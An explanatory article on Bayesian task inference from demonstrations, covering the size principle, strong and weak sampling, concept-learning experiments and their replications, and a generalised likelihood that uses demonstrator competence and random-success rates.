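# Overfitting when a task is inferred from demonstrations: likelihood, priors and the size principle

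## What does it mean to infer a task from demonstrations, and in what two senses can a task be too large?

Inferring a task from demonstrations means working out what someone was trying to do by watching them, well enough to judge whether a different course of action would also have counted as doing it. Roboticists study the problem because people often find it easier to show a machine a job than to describe it precisely. Psychologists study a similar problem in children, who learn what "cat" covers from a few cats that somebody points out. Humans are good at this kind of inference. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, observe that apprentices can tell whether a job has gone right long before they can do it themselves.

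Many tasks usually fit the same behaviour. Someone who walks round a puddle on the way to a door may want dry feet, or may just have happened to take that route. Bayesian inference is a principled way to choose between such explanations, but it can lead to a task that is "too large" in either of two opposing senses.

### Traces, demonstrations and tasks

A *trace* is the complete sequence of an actor's states and actions in one episode. A *demonstration* is a trace that someone produced while trying to perform the task, even if they made a mistake and failed. A *task specification*, or *task* for short, is a rule that sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable.

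*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a task as the set of traces that such a rule accepts. Tasks can then be combined like sets, so the traces that perform both task A and task B are the ones in both sets. In the paper's running example, a robot on a grid of coloured tiles must reach a yellow charging tile without touching red lava, and if it steps in blue water it must visit a brown drying tile before it charges. The rule has to apply to the whole trace because the robot's position on the charger doesn't show whether it is still wet, and so whether it has complied.

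Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, infers a numerical reward for each state that would make the demonstrator's behaviour sensible. The same researchers show that this can be brittle. When they learn rewards on one grid and then remove a single charging tile, the route with the highest reward runs through the lava. A set of acceptable traces still excludes the lava after the change. However, a trace is either in the set or not, so a set can represent "win the race" but not "run as fast as possible".

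### Bayes' rule for tasks

A Bayesian observer starts with a collection of candidate tasks and gives each task $T$ a *prior* probability $P(T)$, its plausibility before any demonstration. The observer then works out how probable the demonstrations $D$ would be if the demonstrator were trying to perform $T$. This is the *likelihood*, $P(D \mid T)$. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior* probability:

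$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(T)\,P(D \mid T)}{\sum_{T'} P(T')\,P(D \mid T')}$$

The denominator sums the same product over every candidate task, so it is identical for all of them. We can therefore compare two tasks using only their numerators.

The likelihood needs a model of the demonstrator, because a task only divides traces into accepted and rejected ones and doesn't determine how often a person pursuing it would produce each one. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) formulates the problem as a search for the task with the largest product of likelihood and prior, and notes that the problem is ill-posed without such a model. In the paper's example, an agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid where wind pushes it down one time in 32, whatever move it attempts. The wind pushes it into the water, and it detours to a drying tile before moving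 on. The detour would be odd if the task were only to avoid lava and reach a charger, since a direct route was open, but it is expected if the task also requires drying off. Only the likelihood distinguishes these two tasks, because both accept the finished trace.

The *likeliest* task, which has the highest likelihood, can differ from the *most probable* task, which has the highest posterior. Suppose task A makes the demonstrations four times as probable as task B does, but B was ten times as plausible beforehand. A is the likelier task, but B is still more probable, by 2.5 to 1.

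The most probable task is also the one with the highest likelihood when the prior treats all candidates alike, but researchers disagree about which prior to use, even within one line of work. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* rules out tasks that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random actions would and gives the rest equal prior probability, so the most probable task is the remaining one with the highest likelihood. Five years later, Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, warned that relying on the likelihood alone overfits, and adopted a prior that favours tasks with short descriptions.

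### Why demonstrations leave the task open

Assume for the moment that the demonstrator never fails. Then any set of traces that contains the demonstrations fits them.

A small invented world shows how little this rules out. An actor makes four moves, each in one of four directions, and the world is deterministic, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible traces. An actor who picked directions at random would produce each trace equally often. A task is any subset of the 256 traces, so there are 2<sup>256</sup> tasks. After three different successful demonstrations, 2<sup>253</sup> tasks remain, and exactly half of these include any given trace that the demonstrator has not shown. An observer who considers only whether a task fits the demonstrations, and has no other reason to prefer one task to another, has therefore learnt nothing about new traces.

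Examples of what *not* to do would help, but they would still not determine the task. Vazquez-Chanlatte takes six short strings, three marked acceptable and three unacceptable, and counts the finite automata that fit all six labels. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string step by step, moves between a fixed number of internal states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. The labels fit 12 automata with two states and 2,243 with three. With no limit on the number of states, infinitely many different rules fit the labels.

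Often there are no negative examples. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, note that collecting them from a medical device or a self-driving car could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. They also cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that positive examples alone cannot guarantee exact identification of such automata, even in the limit. Bayesian methods have a weaker goal than exact identification. They infer a probability distribution over tasks, which one hopes will concentrate on the right task as demonstrations come in.

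Neither simplicity nor smallness is enough on its own to choose among the rules that fit the demonstrations. The simplest rule that fits is a single-state automaton that accepts everything, and the smallest set that fits contains only the demonstrations. Roy and colleagues therefore adopt a double requirement that Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed in 2018. They cap the number of states, and among the automata within the cap that accept every example, they look for one whose accepted set doesn't contain a smaller set accepted by another of these automata. In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as a balance between conciseness and specificity. The result depends heavily on the cap, which somebody has to choose.

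### Extension and description length

Conciseness and specificity correspond to two different sizes.

The *extension* of a task is the set of traces it accepts. A task with a larger extension is *wider*, and one with a smaller extension is *narrower*. The *description length* of a task is the number of bits needed to write it down in a chosen language. Strictly, length is a property of the description, so the same set can have descriptions of different lengths. Vazquez-Chanlatte illustrates this with the strings of 0s and 1s that have an even sum. A two-state automaton that recognises them takes 15 bits to encode, and one with a redundant third state accepts the same strings but takes more bits. The description length of a set means the length of its shortest description.

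The choice of language matters too. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2015) uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Changing the programming language alters every such length by at most a fixed constant. This constant matters little for long descriptions, but for rules that take ten or fifteen bits, it could easily be much larger than the differences in length between them.

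Now add a condition to a rule. "Reach the goal" becomes "reach the goal and avoid the puddle". The wording gets longer. The set of accepted traces can only shrink or stay the same, since every trace must now pass both tests. So one size goes up while the other goes down. In the invented world, let the three tasks below have these sizes (the figures are stipulated, like the world itself):

| Task | Traces accepted | Bits to write down |
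|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 64 | 10 |
| Reach the goal and avoid the puddle | 16 | 15 |
| Exactly the traces shown (*k* distinct traces) | *k* | 10 + 8*k* |

The last row has an 8 because eight bits are enough to identify one of 256 traces. After one demonstration, the list takes 18 bits and accepts one trace, and after three distinct demonstrations it takes 34 bits and accepts three. The list is by far the narrowest and longest of the three tasks.

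This opposition is only a tendency. Vereshchagin and Shen consider a string of a hundred zeros. The set containing only that string is as narrow as a set can be, yet its description is very short, which makes it a good explanation of the data. For a patternless string of a hundred digits, the set containing only that string is just as narrow, but describing it means spelling out the string, and they don't regard it as an explanation. Wide sets can also need long descriptions. A rule that accepts every trace in the small world except five arbitrary ones has 251 traces in its extension, but its description has to list those five.

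People confuse the two sizes. The size principle, which concerns how narrower hypotheses gain from examples that fit them, is about extension. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, state it as a preference for hypotheses that "pick out fewer objects". *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) calls the hypotheses that the principle prefers the simplest ones, and concludes that the principle is equivalent to Occam's razor. If "simplest" means shortest to describe, that is wrong in general. A task defined as the list of demonstrated traces accepts the fewest traces of any task that fits, but its description is not simple.

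### Two ways to overfit

*Overfitting* means choosing a task that fits the demonstrations seen but misclassifies new traces. The task may accept traces it should reject or reject traces it should accept, and each error has a typical cause.

Suppose the true task in the small world is to reach the goal and avoid the puddle, and the demonstrator has shown three distinct traces, all successful. An observer who infers "reach the goal" has chosen a task whose extension is too large. That task accepts all three demonstrations, but it also accepts 48 traces that go through the puddle, which is the first error, accepting what should be rejected. An observer who infers "exactly the traces shown" has chosen a task whose description is too long. That task also accepts all three demonstrations, but it makes the second error, rejecting what should be accepted, because it excludes the 13 other traces that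 reach the goal and stay dry.

Many writers use "overfitting" only for the second error. Roy and colleagues use it for the automaton that accepts only the given examples, and *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) applies it to a formula that merely lists all the differences between the good and the bad examples. Statisticians would often call the first error underfitting. But someone who has only the demonstrations to check against can't tell the two errors apart, because the chosen task fits every demonstration in both cases.

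A long description is risky because each extra clause could write an accidental feature of the demonstrations into the rule. Length alone doesn't make the rule wrong. If the demonstrator eventually showed all 16 correct traces, the list would accept exactly the right set, though it would take 138 bits where 15 would do.

Shah and colleagues ran into a real case of this. Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table. The true rule required the large plate to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. Under one of the priors the researchers tried, the most probable task also required the fork to go down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for that order, but it happened to hold in all but four of the demonstrations. A robot using this rule would judge a correctly set table to be wrong if the spoon went down before the fork.

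Their simulated experiments also show how strongly the likelihood affects which task is inferred. Agents had to visit four points in a fixed order while avoiding threats, and the researchers analysed the demonstrations with the same prior and two likelihoods. The first, inspired by the size principle, gives higher values to formulas with more conditions, as long as the demonstrations satisfy them. It shifted the posterior towards longer, more restrictive formulas, which was the right direction in this case. The second gives the same value to every formula that the demonstrations satisfy, so the prior determined how those formulas ranked, and simple, uninformative ones tended to rank highest. Whether the likelihood favours "larger" tasks therefore depends on which sense of size one means and on how one models the demonstrator.

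## Why does a smaller hypothesis gain from examples that fit it?

Psychologists developed the size principle to explain how people learn a concept from a few examples, and it inspired Shah and colleagues' first likelihood. In the original theory, a learner sees some objects that belong to a concept and has to work out what else belongs, without a demonstrator. A hypothesis $h$ is a set of objects that might be the concept's extension, much like the set of traces that a task picks out, and $|h|$ is the number of objects in $h$.

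### Strong and weak sampling

Suppose somebody draws the examples at random from the true concept, and every member is equally likely to come up on each draw. This is *strong sampling*. If $h$ is the true concept, then each of its members has probability $1/|h|$ of coming up, and everything else has probability zero. When the draws are independent we can multiply these probabilities, so the likelihood of a set $X$ of $n$ examples is:

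$$P(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n} & \text{if all } n \text{ examples belong to } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By the size principle, if hypotheses $A$ and $B$ both fit $n$ examples, $A$ is more likely than $B$ by a factor of $(|B|/|A|)^n$. When $B$ is twice the size of $A$, the factor is 2 after one example and 1,024 after ten.

A smaller hypothesis gains because the probabilities it assigns to possible examples must add up to one. A hypothesis with 50 members divides that total among 50 possible draws, while one with six members divides it among only six, so each draw gets a higher probability. This holds even if small concepts are no more common than large ones.

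*Weak sampling* is the assumption that someone picks objects without regard to the concept and then learns which of them belong to it. For example, a child might point at things around the room while a parent says "yes" or "no". The chance $q(x)$ of picking object $x$ is then the same under every hypothesis. A "yes" has probability one under any hypothesis that contains $x$ and zero under any other. The likelihood of $n$ positive examples is therefore $q(x_1)\,q(x_2)\cdots q(x_n)$ under every hypothesis that fits them, and this factor cancels in Bayes' rule. Examples can still eliminate hypotheses, but they don't change the relative probabilities of those that remain.

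In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum calls the weak-sampling approach "weak Bayes". He considers it a natural model when the learner or some random process chooses the objects, but a poor one when a teacher deliberately provides positive examples.

### Suspicious coincidences

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum uses a game with numbers up to 100. A program accepts only the numbers that belong to some concept. The player sees a few of these numbers, chosen at random, and guesses which others the program would accept. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, "even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit.

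The range contains 50 even numbers and six powers of two (2 to 64). The four examples have a likelihood of $1/50^4$, or 1 in 6,250,000, under "even numbers" and $1/6^4$, or 1 in 1,296, under "powers of two". They are therefore about 4,800 times as likely under "powers of two". With the 16 alone, the ratio would have been only about 8 to 1.

Most people reach the same conclusion without calculating, because it would be odd for a program that accepts every even number to produce four powers of two in a row. The probability of that is $(6/50)^4$, or about 1 in 4,800, which is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio in favor of powers of two. This relationship is exact whenever the narrower hypothesis $A$ lies wholly inside the wider hypothesis $B$, because the probability that $n$ random draws from $B$ all land in $A$ is $(|A|/|B|)^n$. The likelihood ratio therefore measures how surprising it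 would be for every example to fit $A$ if $B$ were true.

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a child who hears an adult call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatians or dogs in general. If the child then hears three more Dalmatians called feps, both meanings still fit, but meeting only Dalmatians would be what they call a "suspicious coincidence" if any dog could have turned up.

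The same calculation applies to the world of 256 traces, where 64 traces reach the goal and 16 of those also avoid the puddle. Suppose the demonstrator picks at random from the traces the true task accepts, and three demonstrations all reach the goal and avoid the puddle. Their likelihood is $1/64^3$, or 1 in 262,144, if the task is only to reach the goal, and $1/16^3$, or 1 in 4,096, if the task is also to avoid the puddle. The demonstrations are therefore $4^3$, or 64, times as likely under the narrower task. If the observer assumed weak sampling instead, the likelihood would not favor either task.

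This is how the size principle works against inferring a task that accepts too much. But a single demonstration through the puddle would reduce the narrower task's likelihood to zero, however many dry ones came before it. The inference also assumes that the demonstrator is equally likely to choose any route the task accepts, whereas people with a goal tend to favour some routes over others. The version for acting agents drops that assumption.

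But likelihood alone favours even narrower hypotheses than the puddle task. "Exactly the three traces shown" has a likelihood of $1/3^3$, or 1 in 27, which is about 152 times that of the puddle task. Similarly, in the number game, "powers of two except 4 and 32" has about 5 times the likelihood of "powers of two". Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set of objects had the same prior probability, the best hypothesis would always be the set of examples already seen, and the learner would never generalise. Their own model gives zero prior probability to nearly every such set. The size principle is useful only for choosing among hypotheses that the prior already makes plausible.

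### From a single example to a rule

The size principle grew out of research on how animals and people extend what they know about one thing to another. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation. As Peterson and Griffiths summarise it, the probability that a second thing shares a property with the first falls exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space", a kind of map on which similar things lie close together. Shepard derived the law from a Bayesian argument about a learner who knows that the property holds in some region of the map but doesn't know how far that region extends.

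Shepard's argument covered one example at a time, and Tenenbaum classes it as weak Bayes. In his papers of the late 1990s, he replaced its likelihood with the one that follows from strong sampling. In 2001, Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended Shepard's derivation to several examples. Linguists had a "subset principle" for learning grammar from positive examples, and Xu and Tenenbaum describe the size principle as a softer, statistical version of it. Stephen Muggleton had independently proposed something similar to the size principle in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning.

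Shepard's law concerns degrees of belief about new objects, and a Bayesian learner can compute these without settling on a single hypothesis. The probability that a new object $y$ belongs to the concept $C$ is the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that contain it:

$$P(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h \,:\, y \in h} P(h \mid X)$$

Researchers call this *hypothesis averaging*. For example, if the two goal tasks from the small world are the only candidates, they can be given equal prior probability. Only the wider task accepts a trace that reaches the goal through the puddle, so the probability that such a trace is acceptable is the posterior probability of that task.

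| Dry demonstrations seen | Lead of the narrower task | Probability that a trace through the puddle is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 1.5% |

The observer starts undecided and ends up close to applying a strict rule, although no demonstration contradicted the wider task. Under weak sampling, the last column would stay at 50%.

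Tenenbaum tested this pattern with eight people who played the number game, rating how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong to the concept. After the single example 16, their ratings were fairly even across most numbers, with 8 slightly more acceptable than 9. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, ratings were close to one for powers of two and close to zero for other numbers. But four examples didn't always produce a sharp rule. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about two or three numbers beyond them.

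The size principle explains why the two sets of four had such different effects. "Powers of two" is about one-eighth the size of its nearest serious rival, so its advantage grows quickly with each example. The second set fits many intervals of nearly the same size. "Numbers from 16 to 23" has eight members and "numbers from 15 to 24" has ten, so after four examples the likelihood of the narrower interval is only about 2.4 times as high. No single interval dominates the average, so belief that a number belongs falls gradually as the number gets farther from the examples.

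Tenenbaum's model had 5,083 hypotheses, made up of mathematical properties and every interval from 1 to 100. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variance in the ratings. This fell to 74% when he used the weak-sampling likelihood instead, and to 47% when he kept the size principle but had the learner commit to the narrowest hypothesis that fitted. Dropping the averaging hurt the fit more than dropping the size principle because a learner who always picks the narrowest hypothesis is far too cautious after one example. The model had two adjustable settings, and Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses by generalising from how people judge the similarity of single digits.

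### Learning a rectangle

The number game depends on what people know about arithmetic. In his other paper, Tenenbaum used a task where people had hardly any such knowledge to draw on. Dots on a screen stood for healthy people, plotted by their cholesterol and insulin levels, and the concept "healthy levels" was some rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The subjects were told that the dots were random examples from inside the rectangle and had to guess where its edges were.

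Here $|h|$ is the area of a rectangle. Let $r$ be the distance between the two outermost of $n$ dots in one direction, and consider a point that lies a distance $d$ beyond the outermost dot in that direction but within the range of the dots in the other. If the prior favours no position or scale, averaging over every possible rectangle gives:

$$P(\text{the point is inside}) = \left(\frac{r}{r+d}\right)^{n-1}$$

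We can find where a learner would draw the edge by setting this to one half. With two dots, the edge lies $r$ beyond the outermost dot. With three dots, this margin shrinks to about 41% of $r$, with ten to 8%, and with 50 to about 1.4%. The margin also grows with the spread of the dots, because widely spaced dots rule out small rectangles.

In Tenenbaum's experiment, six people each made 216 guesses at a rectangle, based on dots on a screen. Tenenbaum independently varied the dots' horizontal range, vertical range and number, from two to 50. When the dots were more spread out, people left a wider margin around them, and when there were more dots, people left a narrower one, as the Bayesian model predicts. A learner who always chose the smallest rectangle would leave no margin, and a weak-sampling learner would leave the same margin every time.

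The formula makes the margin proportional to the range, but people's margins were not proportional when there were only a few dots. Tenenbaum got an excellent fit with a different prior, which expects rectangles of a typical size, set to five units in a window 24 units wide. The likelihood produced the general pattern under either prior, but the close fit depended on which prior was used.

### One Dalmatian or three

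Xu and Tenenbaum applied the idea to word learning. They showed 22 adults photographs of one or three objects with a made-up name, and asked them to pick out the others with that name from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After seeing one example from a narrow category, such as a Dalmatian or a green pepper, people chose 76% of the pictures that matched only at the basic level, the level of everyday words such as "dog" and "pepper". After three examples from the same narrow category, they chose 16%. After three different kinds of dog, they chose 91%.

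Two experiments with three- and four-year-olds, 36 in each, had similar results. In the first, children chose 31% of the basic-level matches after one example and 13% after three. Hearing the word three times might alone have explained the difference, so in the second experiment the experimenter named the single object three times and each of the three objects once. Children then chose 40% of the basic-level matches after one example and 6% after three.

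The effect is hard to explain without something like the size principle. A learner who only eliminates hypotheses gains nothing from the second and third Dalmatians, because they fit every meaning that the first one left open. A learner who tracks how often a word occurs with each feature also gains nothing, because the word has occurred with both dog features and Dalmatian features every time.

The prior also matters. Xu and Tenenbaum report that their model extended words too little to basic-level matches until they gave basic-level categories extra prior probability (passage reproduced in teaching materials from the Centre for Language Evolution, 2021). With that one adjustable setting, the model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the adults' average choices. *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) also examines the role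 of prior knowledge and, as its title indicates, disputes the Bayesian account of how children generalize nouns.

### Attempts to replicate the effect

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) had a different explanation. In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, the three examples were visible together, which makes it easy to compare them and notice small details they share. Outside the laboratory, people usually see examples one at a time. Spencer and colleagues ran the adult experiment with the examples shown together, then one after another for a second each. They also tried six examples in sequence, since the size principle predicts that more examples will narrow the meaning further.

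| Experiment | Basic-level matches chosen after one example | After several narrow examples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, 22 adults | 76% | 16% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, 36 children | 31% | 13% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, 36 children, word heard equally often | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, 19 adults, three together | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, 20 adults, three in sequence | 31% | 53% |
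| Spencer and colleagues, 19 adults, six in sequence | 40% | 52% |

The effect replicated when the examples appeared together, but it reversed when three examples appeared in sequence. With six in sequence, the difference between the conditions was not statistically significant. If sequential presentation were responsible, the size principle would describe learning from examples shown together in a laboratory better than it describes ordinary learning.

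But Spencer and colleagues had also changed the order of the trials. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw the one-example trials first, while people in the two sequential experiments began with the trials that had several narrow examples. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) separated these factors in 12 online experiments, ten of them preregistered, with 50 people each. They measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between conditions in standard deviations. Two exact replications of Xu and Tenenbaum's method gave large effects of 1.27 and 1.20. An exact replication of Spencer and colleagues' method gave −0.43, so the reversal also replicated.

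Trial order explained most of the difference. When the one-example trials came first, the effect was as large as before even with examples presented in sequence, with values between 1.24 and 1.43. When the three-example trials came first, the effect disappeared or reversed. Across all the experiments, including the earlier ones, trial order reliably predicted the size of the effect and presentation timing did not.

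Two supplementary experiments by Spencer and colleagues offer slight evidence of this. The researchers showed the examples together but put the three-example trials first, and concluded that changing the order did not weaken the effect. However, the gap between conditions was only about 8 percentage points in one experiment and 4 in the other, compared with 38 in their main replication.

Lewis and Frank suggest that people carry over what they have seen from one trial to the next. Someone who has just seen three green peppers may treat a later single green pepper as the fourth in a series, and so interpret its name narrowly. This fits the data, since order mainly changed the one-example answers. It would also preserve the size principle, because people would still be counting examples, but more than the experimenter intended. Order can't have produced the effect in Xu and Tenenbaum's children,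 because each child saw either one example for every word or three for every word.

The explanation doesn't fully account for two results. People behaved in much the same way when the later pepper had a different name, although they usually expect different words to have different meanings. Lewis and Frank also offer only what they call a "highly speculative" account of why the effect reversed, rather than disappearing, when the three-example trials came first and the examples appeared in sequence.

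People seem to rely on the size principle more when they know how the examples were chosen. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed it more often when the experimenter made strong sampling explicit, though not consistently even then.

### Evidence from similarity judgements

Peterson and Griffiths looked for the size principle in people's judgements of similarity. They started from a standard model in which the similarity of two objects is the sum of the weights of the features they share. Daniel Navarro and Amy Perfors had pointed out in 2010 that each feature, such as "has wings", picks out a set of objects, just as a hypothesis does. If the features are about equally plausible beforehand, the size principle implies that a feature's weight should be inversely proportional to the number of objects that have it. On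 a graph of the logarithm of weight against the logarithm of that number, the points should fall on a line with a slope of −1.

The researchers estimated the weights from existing similarity ratings and lists of features. In 15 categories from a Belgian database, such as birds, tools and sports, the correlation between log weight and log size was always negative and averaged −0.43. In 17 other datasets it averaged −0.63, though it was almost zero for one set of animals. The second average is weaker evidence than it looks because most of those datasets had fewer than ten features with any weight. The correlation of −1.00 for fish is based on only two features, and two points always lie on a straight line. The consistent direction across datasets is better evidence than any individual figure.

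They then collected new ratings for five sets of 120 photographs and took the features from a neural network trained to recognise images. The correlations ranged from −0.32 to −0.48. These results extend the finding from words to the visual details of particular objects, which are hard to list by hand.

Peterson and Griffiths propose the size principle as a candidate for a second universal law of generalisation. Their correlations support the direction of the prediction more firmly than its exact form, because the slopes varied widely, even between near-identical datasets, for reasons Peterson and Griffiths couldn't identify. The results also don't show that people assume strong sampling, because Navarro and Perfors had derived the same relationship without any sampling, from the idea that people learn features that group similar objects together. Such a learner would give narrow features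 more weight even if nobody had ever drawn an example from a concept.

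## How does the size principle extend to an agent who acts under chance and sometimes fails?

The original size principle counts the traces a task accepts and assumes that a demonstrator is equally likely to produce any of them. This assumption was reasonable in the small world of 256 traces, where nothing happened by chance and the demonstrator never failed, but it isn't when wind can push the demonstrator off course or the demonstrator can make mistakes.

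Chance matters because the world can make some traces common whatever the actor does. In an invented world with a single move, the actor tries to step left or right, and one time in 32 the wind blows them down instead. There are four possible traces, since either attempt can succeed or fail. The tasks "try to step left" and "don't get blown down" each accept two of them. Suppose the actor tries to step left and succeeds ten times in a row. Both tasks accept all ten traces, so counting the traces each task accepts doesn't favor either one. But an actor with no aim would escape the wind 31 times in 32 and try left only half the time. The ten steps are therefore good evidence that the actor wanted to go left, but almost no evidence that they cared about the wind.

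Mistakes cause a different problem, because the original principle rules out a task after a single failure, even if the agent was attempting that task. For example, if an apprentice dropped a plate while laying a table, the principle would rule out laying the table as the task.

### Competence and random success

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., NeurIPS 2018) deals with both problems by replacing the count with two probabilities. The *random-success rate* of a task $T$, $q_T$, is the probability that an actor who chooses every action uniformly at random would satisfy it. The demonstrator's *competence*, $p_T$, is the probability that the demonstrator satisfies the task when trying to.

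In the one-move world, the random-success rates are 1/2 for stepping left and 31/32 for escaping the wind, so they distinguish two tasks that counting could not. In the small world, the rates are 64/256 (0.25) for "reach the goal" and 16/256 (0.0625) for "reach the goal and avoid the puddle".

An observer can calculate a random-success rate from a model of the world, but competence also depends on the demonstrator and is usually unknown. In the 2022 dissertation, Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests assuming a value when there are only a few demonstrations, and using the share of demonstrations that satisfy the task when there are many. The 2018 paper uses the share, which has to be calculated separately for each candidate task. If someone reaches the goal in all ten demonstrations but goes through the puddle in two of them, their estimated competence is 1 at reaching the goal and 0.8 at reaching it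 dry.

### Deriving the likelihood

These two numbers don't determine how probable each trace is. A demonstrator who succeeds nine times in ten might take the same successful route every time or a different one on each attempt. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore use the *principle of maximum entropy*, which means that of all the probability distributions that meet the known constraints, they choose the one that adds the least further structure. The only constraint here is how often the demonstrator succeeds, so the model's demonstrator otherwise behaves as much like a random actor as possible.

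Let $w(\xi)$ be the probability that a random actor produces the trace $\xi$. It is the chance of picking each action in the trace, multiplied by the chance that the world responds to each action as it did. Let $T(\xi)$ be 1 if the task accepts the trace and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum entropy distribution then has the form:

$$P(\xi \mid T) = w(\xi)\,\frac{e^{\lambda T(\xi)}}{Z}$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how strongly the demonstrator favours success, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A trace's probability is therefore its random probability multiplied by $e^{\lambda}/Z$ if it succeeds and by $1/Z$ if it fails.

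We can find both factors by adding up the traces. By definition, the random probabilities of all the successful traces sum to $q_T$, and those of the failed traces sum to $1 - q_T$. After the multiplication, the successes must sum to the demonstrator's competence and the failures to the rest:

$$\frac{e^{\lambda}}{Z}\,q_T = p_T \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{Z}\,(1 - q_T) = 1 - p_T$$

Dividing each equation by its random probability gives the two factors, and so the likelihood of a single demonstration:

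$$P(\xi \mid T) = w(\xi) \times \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_T}{q_T} & \text{if } T \text{ accepts } \xi \\[2ex] \dfrac{1 - p_T}{1 - q_T} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under the *generalised size principle*, a successful demonstration favours tasks that a random actor would rarely satisfy, and it favours them more if the demonstrator is good at them. A failed demonstration has a low but nonzero likelihood when the demonstrator is competent.

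The dissertation also solves for $\lambda$, showing that $e^{\lambda}$ is the demonstrator's odds of success divided by the random actor's. In the small world, a random actor's odds are 1 to 3. A demonstrator who reaches the goal nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1, so $e^{\lambda}$ is 27. If the demonstrator does no better than random, $\lambda$ is zero and the likelihood is $w(\xi)$ for every task.

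The model treats the demonstrator as if they tossed a weighted coin to decide whether the attempt will succeed, then acted at random, starting again until the result matched the coin. Successful routes no longer have to be equally likely, but they must occur in the same proportions as among a random actor's successes. This is still a strong assumption, because people usually prefer a direct route to a meandering one. The dissertation offers a way to include this preference by changing the model of the world rather than the task. If each episode can end at any step with a fixed probability, longer routes are more likely to be cut off, so shorter routes become more probable.

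For $n$ independent demonstrations, of which $k$ satisfy the task, the likelihoods multiply:

$$P(D \mid T) = W \left(\frac{p_T}{q_T}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1 - p_T}{1 - q_T}\right)^{n-k}$$

Here $W$ is the probability that a random actor would have produced all $n$ traces. It is the same for every task, so it cancels when we compare tasks. Once the observer has the two rates, all it needs from the demonstrations is the number that satisfy each candidate.

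This makes comparisons easy, but it discards information about how the demonstrator failed. The formula multiplies a failed trace's random probability by the same factor whether the demonstrator slipped one step short of the goal or walked the other way. A human observer would take the near miss as a sign that the person was heading for the goal, but in this model it counts against that task, because the factor for a failure is below one whenever the demonstrator is better than random.

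### Recovering the original principle

Suppose now that the demonstrator never fails and the world is deterministic. Suppose also that all $N$ possible traces have the same length and the same choice of actions at every step. A random actor then produces each trace with probability $1/N$, and the random-success rate is the number of accepted traces, $|T|$, divided by $N$. For a trace that the task accepts, the likelihood becomes:

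$$P(\xi \mid T) = \frac{1}{N} \times \frac{1}{|T|/N} = \frac{1}{|T|}$$

This is the size principle for one example. For the puddle task, 1/256 divided by 0.0625 is 1/16, the same value we got by counting.

The 2018 paper doesn't mention the size principle, but in section 4.4 of the 2022 dissertation, Vazquez-Chanlatte writes that under deterministic dynamics the result "exactly coincides with the size principle from concept learning", and calls it the "generalized size principle" in the notes at the end of the chapter. The match is exact only if competence is also 1. If competence is lower but equal for two tasks, it cancels for the successful demonstrations, so the ratio between the tasks still depends only on their sizes.

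The number of accepted traces also does not account for differences in trace length. If some episodes can end after two moves and others after ten, a random actor is far more likely to produce any particular short trace than any particular long one, even in a world without chance. The random-success rate accounts for this difference in probability.

The same chapter uses the result to explain an earlier kind of Bayesian model, which scores a task by how many conditions it joins with "and". Shah and colleagues' first likelihood, which favoured longer formulas, works this way. An added condition usually lowers the random-success rate, so counting conditions is a rough substitute for measuring that rate. It is a poor substitute when a condition is nearly impossible to violate. "Reach the goal and don't leave the planet" has one more condition than "reach the goal", but a random actor satisfies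 both equally often, so under the generalised principle the extra condition doesn't raise the task's likelihood.

### Ten demonstrations, with and without a failure

This example uses the small invented world, with ten demonstrations and two candidate tasks: reaching the goal and reaching it dry. The figures below come from applying the formula to that world, not from an experiment.

If all ten demonstrations satisfy both tasks and the demonstrator is equally competent at both, competence cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Each demonstration is then 0.25/0.0625, or 4, times as likely under the narrower task, so the ten together are $4^{10}$, or about 1.05 million, times as likely.

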